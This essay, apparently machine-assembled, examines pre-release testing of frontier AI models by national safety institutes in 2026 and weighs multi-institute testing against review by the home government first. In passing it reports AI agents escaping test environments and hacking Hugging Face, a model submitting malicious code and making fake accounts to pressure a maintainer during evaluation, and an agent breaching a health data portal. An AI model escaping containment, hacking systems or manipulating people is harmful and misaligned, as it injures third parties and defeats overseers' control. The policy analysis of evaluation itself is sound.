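# Testing AI models before release by several national AI safety institutes at once: benefits and costs

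## How governments test AI models before release, and what they have done together

Several governments run small technical bodies that test the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, in some cases before the public can use them. These bodies are usually called AI safety institutes, though their official names vary. The British and American governments announced the first two in November 2023. Institute staff look for abilities that could do serious harm, such as help with a biological weapon or with breaking into computer networks. They also look for weaknesses in developers' safeguards against such use. A test of this kind before release is called a pre-deployment evaluation.

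The American and British governments conducted all the publicly known joint evaluations of AI models before release. People disagree about whether more institutes should test the same unreleased model. Another institute may catch a danger that the others missed, but including it takes time and staff, and gives one more organization access to a closely guarded commercial product that may be dangerous.

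### The institutes and their powers

In *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024) found that the British, American and Japanese institutes share a basic design. All three are technical government bodies with a clear mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. Their work centres on evaluations, and they also do research, help write standards and connect governments with industry. The European Union's AI Office does much of the same work but, unlike the institutes, also regulates the AI market across the Union.

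UK AISI grew out of an April 2023 government taskforce. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, when it became the AI Security Institute. It cannot require anyone to provide a model for testing. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that it depends on developers' goodwill and that only new legislation would change this.

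Its American counterpart, part of the Commerce Department, has changed its name twice. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the name on its agreements with developers. By October 2026, it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). It has no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Two former officials said that the administration had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. A bill to establish the center in law cleared a House committee in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

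On paper, developers can refuse testing in the United States, as they can in Britain. An executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 lets federal agencies vet the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, but it describes participation as voluntary, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026). *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the framework for testing models' hacking abilities that followed in August is also voluntary.

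But the US government has other ways to influence companies based in the US. O'Brien reported that in the same month as the order, OpenAI restricted a new model to customers the administration had approved, at the administration's request. Anthropic took two models offline to comply with a directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. Developers presumably consider this when deciding whether to volunteer a model to CAISI. UK AISI has no comparable leverage over OpenAI or Anthropic, which are both based in San Francisco.

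### One evaluation, from agreement to publication

Because neither institute can compel a developer, an evaluation starts with an agreement on what the testers may see and when. CAISI's agreements cover evaluation before release, assessment afterwards and shared research, and they allow testing in classified settings, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency. Even when CAISI is the only institute testing a model, specialists from other parts of the US government can join in, and they give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of officials who work on AI and national security.

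The developer then supplies a version of the model. Frontier models normally come with safeguards, the measures that stop a model from helping with harmful requests or acting harmfully. NIST said that developers frequently give CAISI models with these safeguards reduced or removed. This lets testers find out whether a model *could* help someone build a weapon without having to work around its refusals or risk mistaking a refusal for an inability. Testers who want to know whether the safeguards work need the model as customers will use it, so a thorough evaluation needs both versions. If two institutes receive different versions, their results may differ for that reason alone.

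What the testers do next is best documented for the UK, in the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which dates from before the change of name. The institute gave priority to these areas:

- biology and chemistry, meaning help towards a weapon;
- cyber, meaning the ability to attack computer systems;
- autonomy, meaning the ability to carry out long sequences of actions with little human oversight (when the US and UK institutes tested models together in 2024, they approached this through tasks in software and AI development);
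- safeguards, and how well they stand up to people who try to get past them;
- effects on society, such as whether a model can manipulate what people believe.

The cheapest method is to have the model answer a large set of questions and have a second model grade the answers, using a marking scheme written by experts. The testers check the automatic grades against grades from human experts. To test cyber skills, they often use "capture the flag" tasks, in which the model gets a set of software tools and has to find a hidden string of text on a target computer. These tasks are easy to score because the model either finds the string or does not.

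Other methods need human participants. In red teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model, either by following a fixed scenario or by starting from a broad goal and seeing how far they get. In an uplift study, testers measure whether people with the model do better at a task than people with only existing tools, such as a search engine. Uplift studies come closest to answering the question that governments care about, but they are slow and hard to design, and UK AISI does not think it practical to run one for every ability that worries it.

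The institute therefore tests in tiers. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a written report. If the results are worrying or surprising, testers spend another one to two weeks on partly manual work. If those results are also worrying, they move to full red teaming and perhaps an uplift study, which can take several weeks. A model that goes through every stage could easily take more than a month to test, longer than the 30 days in the American order. This approach also assumes that the quick tests don't miss problems the slower ones would have caught, which the AI Security Institute itself considered an open question.

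Every one of these results depends on elicitation: the prompting, tools and effort that testers use to bring out what a model can do. They may reword the questions, train the model further on similar tasks, or build software around it that lets it manage files and retry when it fails. A low score can mean that the model lacks an ability, or that nobody found the way to draw it out. UK AISI admitted that it had a long way to go before it could claim to reach the ceiling that a determined attacker might. (The error can also run the other way. If testers tune their prompts on the same tasks they later use for scoring, the model looks better than it is, so the institute keeps the two sets apart.)

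The testers then send their findings to the developer, which can fix the flaws and return the model for more testing. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described this cycle in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). UK AISI and CAISI both work this way with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit UK AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through tests before release. Finding and fixing flaws is probably the most useful result of the process, and also the hardest for outsiders to check, since repaired flaws leave little public trace.

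Neither institute passes or fails models, and the developer decides whether to release. The AI Security Institute considered the science too young for a test to certify that a model is safe. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI systems, told NPR that it is hard to make results meaningful outside the specific settings of the test.

Institutes publish their results last, if at all. UK AISI has put some of its results on its website, including a report on the cyber abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. NIST said that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased. According to ABC News, CAISI has since stopped publishing its reports altogether, and members of Congress began asking why in August. The public record is therefore a poor guide to how much testing takes place,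 and it is becoming a worse one for the United States.

### Who signed with whom in May 2026

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI from August 2024, which it had since renegotiated to suit the Trump administration's priorities (MeriTalk, *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*). It then had agreements with five of the leading American developers.

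Microsoft signed agreements with both CAISI and UK AISI, according to its *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*. ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* reported that Google DeepMind and xAI had also agreed to hand models to both, but the parties' own announcements do not support this. The AI Security Institute's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* named only Microsoft, and NIST's release concerned only CAISI. Google DeepMind or xAI may well give UK AISI access on other terms, but neither announced it that day.

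The two Microsoft agreements also differ in content. Microsoft is to work with CAISI on methods, datasets and workflows for probing models for unexpected behaviour and misuse. It is to study with UK AISI how to evaluate dangerous abilities and safeguards, and how chatbots deal with people in sensitive situations. Microsoft said in general terms that it would test its frontier models with both bodies, but it described its work with UK AISI mainly as research. NIST said explicitly that CAISI would evaluate models before release. A developer can therefore sign agreements with two governments on the same day without the two governments testing the same model at the same time or sharing their findings.

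Other governments are seeking access to frontier models. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority has an agreement with Microsoft that includes work on a policy for "trusted access" to these models, TechNode Global reported. This work is meant to settle the terms of access and does not itself give the authority a model to test.

### The Network

Ten members founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, which became chair. In their mission statement, the members promised to work together on research, good testing practice, common ways of interpreting test results, and sharing tools so that more countries could take part (Jackson, 2024, *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety*), but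 they did not promise one another access to unreleased models.

The members started from very different positions. A month earlier, Araujo and colleagues had counted seven jurisdictions with an institute or something like one, and Australia, Kenya and Korea were not among them. Of the seven, Singapore had repurposed an existing research centre, and Canada had published almost nothing about its plans. The UK would therefore have been better placed than Kenya to accept an invitation to "all members" to test a model.

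In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator. Its membership stayed the same. The British government's release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, attributed the change to evolving priorities. The new name drops the word "safety" and describes fairly well the Network's current work on how to measure.

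### Four things that all go by the name of joint testing

Officials and journalists use "joint" for several kinds of cooperation that ask very different things of a developer.

| Kind of cooperation | What the institutes do | Must the developer share an unreleased model with more than one institute? |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel testing before release | Two or more institutes test the same unreleased model | Yes |
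| Joint testing exercise | Members test a model that is already public, to compare and improve their methods | No |
| Sharing results | One institute tests a model and tells the others what it found | No, though it may have to let the findings travel |
| Agreeing on methods | Members settle how to design, run and report tests | No |

Only the UK and US AI safety institutes have jointly tested models before release, as far as published reports show. In April 2024 they agreed to test advanced models jointly, share research and access to models, and lend each other experts, according to a notice from the AI Security Institute. Later that year they tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release and published the results.

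The Network's own testing belongs in the second row. Its joint testing exercises began in 2024 with Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had already released publicly, so the testing put no secrets at risk and didn't need a developer's permission.

Sharing results is harder to trace, because most of it would happen in private. The April 2024 agreement provides for it between the UK and the US. For the wider Network, the clearest sign of interest is an essay by the Canadian institute on what evaluators should disclose, summarised in the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The Canadian institute favours as much openness as possible about a test's purpose and method, while withholding details such as datasets on chemical or biological hazards and ways to defeat safeguards. This principle covers what institutes publish and does not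 commit any of them to tell nine others what it found in an unreleased model.

The Network has done more to agree on methods than on anything else. At the founding meeting, the members settled on a list of qualities that any risk assessment should have, including reproducibility. Early in 2026 they published a set of agreed practices and open questions on automated tests, which NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* describes. Their first full guidance document followed in July, around the time of a meeting in Seoul. It covers how to choose a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks), which settings to hold constant so that results can be compared, how to improve elicitation step by step, and what records to keep. The members plan to cover AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, next. Some methods have converged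 without any document, because several national institutes already run their tests on Inspect, free software from UK AISI, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri note.

There is no public record of the Network as a whole testing an unreleased model. It may have done so privately, since CAISI has done a lot of testing without publishing it, but this seems unlikely. A test by ten governments would be difficult to keep quiet, and the members have been keen to publicise far smaller achievements. Their accounts of their work, from San Francisco in 2024 to Seoul in 2026, describe guidance, workshops and exercises on public models. A network-level evaluation, in which several institutes test the same unreleased model under a common arrangement, remains a proposal, so evidence on its likely effects has to come from the bilateral tests and the exercises on public models.

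There are three positions on that proposal. Some want to give more institutes access before release, arguing that each brings skills, languages and independence that the others lack. Others want foreign institutes to wait until the developer's own government has finished its review. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic for this in September 2026, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), but backed down the following month. A third group wants every member to have the same tests, tools and guidance, but would give unreleased models only to the few institutes that can secure them and make good use of the testing time.

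## The case for letting more institutes test before release

Supporters of wider testing start from the fact that companies in a few countries build frontier models that affect people almost everywhere. In *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, Adam Beaumont, then interim director of UK AISI, argued that advanced AI systems are global products, "so our approach to evaluating them has to be global too".

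Few officials explicitly ask for several governments to test the same unreleased model. Most call for cooperation on testing without saying who should get access to the model. This matters because a developer gives away much less by allowing a test report to be shared than by giving another organisation access to its model. Some arguments for wider testing require that access, but others would be almost as strong if governments only saw the results of someone else's test.

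### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

The broadest political support for more testing came on 21 September 2026, when Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched a joint statement during the UN General Assembly. Two months earlier, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, an AI company, as CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards* recounts. The text is on the website of the Office of the President of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its signatories want:

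- companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, with enough access for qualified evaluators to assess the risks;
- governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in all regions have access to expertise and "trusted evaluation";
- UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds.

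Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed at the launch. (Some press reports gave 21 or 22 countries, probably because Finland's president and prime minister both signed.) Five of the Network's ten members signed: Australia, Canada, the European Union, Kenya and Singapore. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the next day that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed. These include the two governments whose institutes have jointly tested unreleased models, the United States and the United Kingdom.

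The Call remains open to other leaders, and Stubb hopes that the US and China will join, according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026). None of the absent powers appears to have joined. In October, Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) still counted 20 countries and the EU, and noted Britain's absence.

The Hindustan Times (2026) pointed out that the Call is not binding, sets no thresholds and creates no global testing regime. The Call also doesn't specify who the qualified evaluators should be, so they could be private auditors, one national institute, several, or staff of the new institution. The line about trusted evaluation in all regions comes closest to demanding wide testing, but a country could have trusted evaluation without testing a model itself, as long as it received a report from someone it trusted.

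Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, objected that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before. He wants governments to enforce existing European law and laws against hacking, and to make developers liable, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. His objection is a good argument against waiting for a new UN institution but a weaker one against wider testing by existing institutes, since a developer can give another institute access by signing an agreement.

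On 9 November President Macron announced a separate Paris Call, which seven companies signed, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. They promised to disclose known risks and to build in ways to shut models down, and non-sensitive evaluation results are to go into a public directory, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The French presidency gave no timetable or penalties. Stanciuc reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the text is too weak. Still, several leading developers have accepted in principle that outsiders should see some results, though they have not gone as far on letting additional governments test.

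### Five arguments

The reasons that people give for wider testing come down to five arguments, which work as follows:

1. Institutes differ in expertise and in the languages their staff speak. Some dangers show up only to testers with the right knowledge or language. More institutes will therefore find more dangers.
2. Any tester can miss something, and a second team working separately will not make all the same mistakes. A second test will therefore catch some of what the first one missed.
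3. A model can harm people far from its developer's home country. Their governments have to protect them, and the developer's government has interests of its own. They should therefore not have to rely on its word.
4. Few governments employ people who can test frontier models, and people learn to test by testing. Taking part in evaluations therefore builds skill where it is scarce.
5. An institute can lose its access to models at short notice. If only one or two institutes test, oversight may stop when that happens. Several institutes should therefore be able to do the work.

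### Finding more dangers

Governments have appealed to the institutes' different strengths since they first planned the Network. When they agreed in Seoul in May 2024 to create it, they wanted "complementarity and interoperability" between their institutes' technical work, according to *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes*, a release from the British science and technology department (DSIT). Britain and Canada renewed their AI security partnership in October 2026 on the same reasoning. The partnership combines Canadian strength in AI research with British experience in testing, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* (2026).

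A model might refuse a dangerous request in English and answer it in Malay, and a team of English speakers might never find out. But an institute can use much of its special knowledge without access to the model. Singapore's institute could get most of the benefit by writing test questions in Malay, having UK AISI run them, and grading the answers itself.

Red teaming is harder to do remotely, because the specialist has to read each answer before deciding what to try next. But the specialist can travel to an institute that already has access to the model. Britain and Canada are exploring staff exchanges, and a Canadian biologist on secondment in London would bring the same knowledge as a Canadian team with its own access. The need for expertise is therefore a much stronger argument for bringing in more kinds of specialists than for giving more institutes access.

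Checking the first tester's work is different, and I think of the five arguments it is the one that most clearly needs access.

If UK AISI reports that a model scored low on writing attack code, a reader in Tokyo cannot tell whether the model is weak or was poorly elicited. Full transcripts would let that reader spot some errors, such as a wrong grade or a broken task. But someone has to try better elicitation to find out whether it would raise the score.

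A second test adds more when the two teams work more independently. Several institutes use the same software, Inspect, and if they also use the same test sets, they may all miss a flaw for the same reason. The case is also stronger for a second or third tester than for a tenth, since each new team has fewer missed dangers left to find.

Governments rarely say in public that another institute's work needs checking. The closest the British and Canadian plans come to saying so is a promise to explore "coordinated evaluation activities". That could mean that two teams test the same model independently, or that they divide up the work and neither checks the other's results.

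### Not depending on another government's word

Officials make this argument more often than any other, usually by pointing out that the risks cross borders. Lawrence Wong, Singapore's prime minister, gave this reason when he said that "effective safeguards will require international cooperation" (The Straits Times, *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*). Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, told the G20 in August that frontier AI risks "will not respect national borders" (Fitzgerald, 2026, *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*). Bailey's point explains why other countries have a stake in testing, but it does not show which of them should do it.

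The American directive of June 2026, which barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, was a concrete example of this dependence. Macron called it "strictly nationalist" at that month's G7 summit and urged the US to share its best models, according to KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026). At the same summit, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for an international forum to set accepted testing standards and provide impartial analysis of what models can do.

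The G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would let selected countries or companies outside the US use advanced American models to strengthen their cyber defences, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. The scheme would give access for use rather than testing, but both kinds of access respond to a similar worry that a government that knows nothing about a model until its release has no time to prepare for what people may do with it.

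A government that distrusts a tester needs more than access to its results, but that does not by itself mean every government must run its own tests. Støre compared the institution he wants to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The IAEA inspects nuclear sites so that its members can rely on its findings instead of inspecting one another. By that analogy, the remedy for dependence on Washington is one tester that many countries trust and that gives them results before a model is released.

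*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that national regimes oversee developers and that an International AI Agency, which could grow out of the Network, harmonise and monitor those regimes. Institutes and other independent testers would get structured access to models, and perhaps to their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. In time, regulators could use the test results to decide whether to allow a release. This would make the tests much more valuable, because today a foreign institute that finds a serious danger can warn its own government and the developer but cannot stop the release.

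### Building skill and keeping oversight going

There is clear demand for testing skills. In April 2026 UK AISI evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos and showed that the model could exploit security weaknesses. Liz Kendall, then Britain's technology secretary, said that many other countries wanted to learn from the institute's work, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). In the UK Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), signed on 12 November, ministers committed to explore sharing testing practice and knowledge of the risks of advanced systems. The statement does not promise access to unreleased models and creates no legal obligations.

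Norway's arrangement suggests why this is the weakest of the five arguments for access before release. Newcomers need to run tests themselves, because reading results would not teach them enough. But they can practise on public models, as the Network's members do in their joint exercises, and learn by working alongside experienced testers. They would miss experience with models whose safeguards the developer has reduced or removed. A developer could provide such a version after release, when it has fewer commercial secrets to lose, though the version would still be dangerous in the wrong hands.

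The worry about losing access became more pressing in September 2026. Anthropic had withheld its latest model from UK AISI, according to The Business Times' *UK’s Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US*. CAISI had stopped publishing its reports. If one of the two institutes loses access and the other publishes nothing, other governments have no results to read, so shared results cannot replace a backup tester.

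A backup institute doesn't have to test every model. It needs an agreement with the developer, a secure place to work and staff with recent testing experience, so it probably has to test an unreleased model now and then. A backup helps only if the two institutes are unlikely to lose access for the same reason. A Canadian institute could step in after a budget cut at UK AISI or a dispute between UK AISI and a developer, but a US order barring all foreigners from a model would shut out the British, Canadian and Japanese institutes at once.

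### Britain's offer and the Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, told a parliamentary committee that nations must agree to keep humans in control of AI. He said he was "opening up the capabilities and expertise of our AI Security Institute to other countries", according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). According to HeadTopics' *UK PM Burnham warns AI could outpace human control* (2026), he cited a letter from the institute, which said it was "highly uncertain" but warned that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them.

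Burnham also wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's presidency in 2027. He proposed four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents;
- independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks;
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

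Burnham has offered to share UK AISI's expertise, but the institute receives the models it tests under agreements with developers and presumably cannot pass them on. The offer could mean training, tools, early results or tests on another country's behalf, and his office did not specify which. Any of these would help countries that lack skilled testers, and early results would help those that trust Britain more than they trust Washington. None would provide a second opinion on UK AISI's own work. If other governments relied on the British institute instead of building their own, there could be fewer independent testers than before.

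The compact is at an early stage. UK AISI was to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami in December, and the leaders are due to meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026). In early December few people knew what form the agreement would take. Burnham was likely to begin private talks rather than make any substantive move in Miami, according to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, citing Politico.

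One senior figure familiar with the British discussions told Politico that the government needed something like a coalition of the willing, because the Trump administration resists international regulation. Such a coalition could agree on standards without the United States, but it would struggle to get unreleased American models if Washington objected.

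## The case for review by the developer's own government first

In September 2026, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their new models from UK AISI until US authorities had reviewed them. The request concerned the order of testing and was not a permanent ban.

### Why the home government might go first

A government has legal powers over companies on its territory that foreign governments lack. The US can make an American developer act if a test of its model turns up something alarming, so it makes sense for such findings to reach Washington early. Washington's June directive against Anthropic was the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

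The home government may also know things that it can't tell outsiders. The June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), sets up a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers signals intelligence, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Testers who know which weaknesses a hostile intelligence service already exploits can check whether a model makes those attacks easier. Sharing their test questions with a foreign institute could reveal what they know.

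In September the White House gave a third reason, the security of American systems. Mint reported that a senior official had told Politico the US wanted to review the models and secure its own systems before partners received them. A model that can find security flaws is useful to both attackers and defenders. If American defenders get it first, they can fix the flaws it finds before more people can exploit them. Regan (2026) reported in *AI could breach government and business defenses in months* that the intelligence agencies of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand had warned in June that AI models able to overwhelm government defences were months away.

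British experience suggests that such a head start is valuable. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said in October that two government pilots had used frontier AI to find and address more than a thousand vulnerabilities. The government's monitoring service had also cut the time needed to fix a weakness from 50 days to eight, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. The American order allows 30 days for review, so a government that needs eight days to fix a weakness can fix many before the period ends, but one that needs 50 will still be exposed.

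Under the order, those 30 days run up to the planned release to "other trusted partners", which may come before a public launch. The US government helps to choose these partners. The order doesn't mention foreign institutes, so the government and the developer would presumably decide whether UK AISI counts as a trusted partner and gets a model before the public does.

### What happened between April and October 2026

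In April, UK AISI was the only government body outside the US with access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos for safety testing. It published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). A minister told the House of Lords that UK AISI also had access to the related Claude Fable 5 before its release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

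Early review by the home government did not prevent a dispute after the release of Anthropic's Fable 5. Anthropic had tested the model's safeguards for thousands of hours before launch with help from the US government and UK AISI, according to Sharma in *Why US has restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos*. On 12 June, three days after the launch, a US directive restricted foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Louise Marie Hurel in *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI. Anthropic understood that officials had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but said the officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow flaw.

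The administration restored access after weeks of negotiation, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director was one of two offices behind the June request that OpenAI limit its new model, GPT-5.6. Both measures restricted who could use a model, and neither was aimed specifically at foreign testers.

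Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for a limited group of American organisations and did not give it to UK AISI. The institute had never missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. British officials worried about a wider protectionist shift among American companies. But Anthropic said in its announcement that it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to more partners, including international ones, Stan reported. This suggests that the government had some say in who got the model.

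Politico revealed on 24 September that the White House request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. The senior official described prior review as "our policy with every new frontier model". CNA reported that the companies were to hold the models back "until a US review". According to Business Standard, a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. Representatives for Trump and the two companies did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day, Narayan announced that Britain had worked with the US to "retain access" to the most powerful models before release, so public confirmation of both the request and the reversal came from the British side.

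Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, but that is the time between two newspaper reports. If the request was already in force when Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, British testers waited at least 40 days, longer than the maximum in the executive order. Anthropic has not publicly explained why it left UK AISI out, so the request is a likely but unproven reason.

The official's word "every" also needs qualifying. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) reports that the administration decided in August to review only closed models, which their developers tightly control. UK AISI also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in September. This fits a policy of American testers going first if they had already finished testing Astra, but nobody has published the dates of the tests.

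### What UK AISI missed, and what the delay achieved

Only one missed model has been publicly confirmed. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* linked these launches to the White House request, but neither company confirmed whether UK AISI had tested the models.

| Model | Launch in 2026 | Did UK AISI have it before release? |
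|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos | April | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | Yes |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Unconfirmed |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Limited access at first | Yes, before wider release |

Narayan said on 12 October that UK AISI was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Reports of the September request named only OpenAI and Anthropic, so the Gemini test doesn't show that either company had resumed sharing. Narayan was "very confident" that Britain would be able to test the latest generation of models, but he did not say whether that included Mythos 5.1.

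Nobody has shown that the delay did harm. There is no public example of a danger in Mythos 5.1 that British testers would have caught, and because few organisations had the model, a missed flaw would have had less chance to cause damage. Nobody has shown a benefit either. The administration has not said how many flaws it fixed in American systems before partners received a model, so outsiders can judge the policy only by its reasoning. It could publish a total without revealing secrets, much as Britain did for its pilots.

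### Going first or going alone

Legal authority and classified knowledge are good reasons for American testers to start early. But they don't require anyone else to wait, because UK AISI can test the same model in the same weeks. The one general reason for a delay is the wish to secure American systems, since a head start lasts only while others lack the model. (A review could also find that a particular model is too dangerous to hand over. In that case the developer shouldn't release it either, and allied governments would need to know about the danger quickly.)

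Making the British wait protects American systems only if British testing adds a risk, which it might. UK AISI (2026) disclosed that during its own cyber evaluations, Mythos 5 attacked a real software project, submitting malicious code and creating fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The institute found no real-world harm but called the incident serious. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's models have also escaped the companies' own tests. Any tester can lose control of a model in this way, which is a reason to demand secure test environments from both American and British testers.

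American organisations outside government were also already using Mythos 5.1. They belonged to Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for using its models to find and fix flaws, so giving them the model fits the aim of securing American systems. Nobody has publicly explained why a British government institute that had handled earlier versions posed a greater risk than these organisations.

The head start may be getting shorter as well. The Next Web reported that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, matched or beat Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark. Attackers who can use a comparable model from elsewhere don't have to wait for the American review to end. Hurel thinks closed models have an advantage in the most advanced hacking, at least for now. If she is right, a delay of a few weeks still gives some protection.

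Whether the home government ends up as the only tester before release depends mostly on timing. If American testers use all 30 days and UK AISI only then runs its automated tests, the developer has to wait up to about six weeks instead of one month. A company racing its competitors will be tempted to launch as soon as the Americans finish, before UK AISI has tested the model. To prevent this, a policy of letting the home government go first would need a deadline for that government and a guaranteed period for other testers before launch. The executive order has the deadline but not the guaranteed period, and the September request, as reported, had neither.

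If the US reviewed models alone, it would also lose the help of an experienced second team that it doesn't pay for, which matters because CAISI's budget is small. The NSA's part in the review makes up for some of this loss, at least on hacking.

### The replies from Britain and other countries

The British government avoided a public quarrel. Its spokesperson said Britain would keep working with the US and other partners on testing. Henry de Zoete, UK AISI's director, played down the loss in a letter to a parliamentary committee. He wrote that the institute's relationships let it test models that represent "industry-wide capability jumps", and gave GPT-6 Astra as an example. This is a fair point if Mythos 5.1 was only a modest update, but UK AISI could not check that without the model.

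Britain's better reply is that it too has systems to secure. Narayan called a breach of the country's cyber defences "likely, if not inevitable", according to LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns*. The day before Politico's story, Australian officials disclosed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal in June. If the US government needs weeks with a model to protect its hospitals and banks, the British and Australian governments presumably do too. They get no such time if the model is released to the public on the day the American review ends.

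Hurel objects that other governments have no recourse. The threshold for a covered model is classified, so a foreign institute can't tell whether a model has to go through American review first. It has no published criteria to meet and nowhere to appeal. She also asks whether 30 days is the minimum a cyber review needs or just what the parties could agree on. She contrasts the American process with the EU's AI Act, under which the AI Office can demand information and evaluate models on a published legal basis. She wants published rules on what triggers a review and who qualifies as a trusted partner, though she doesn't object to governments having access or to some secrecy.

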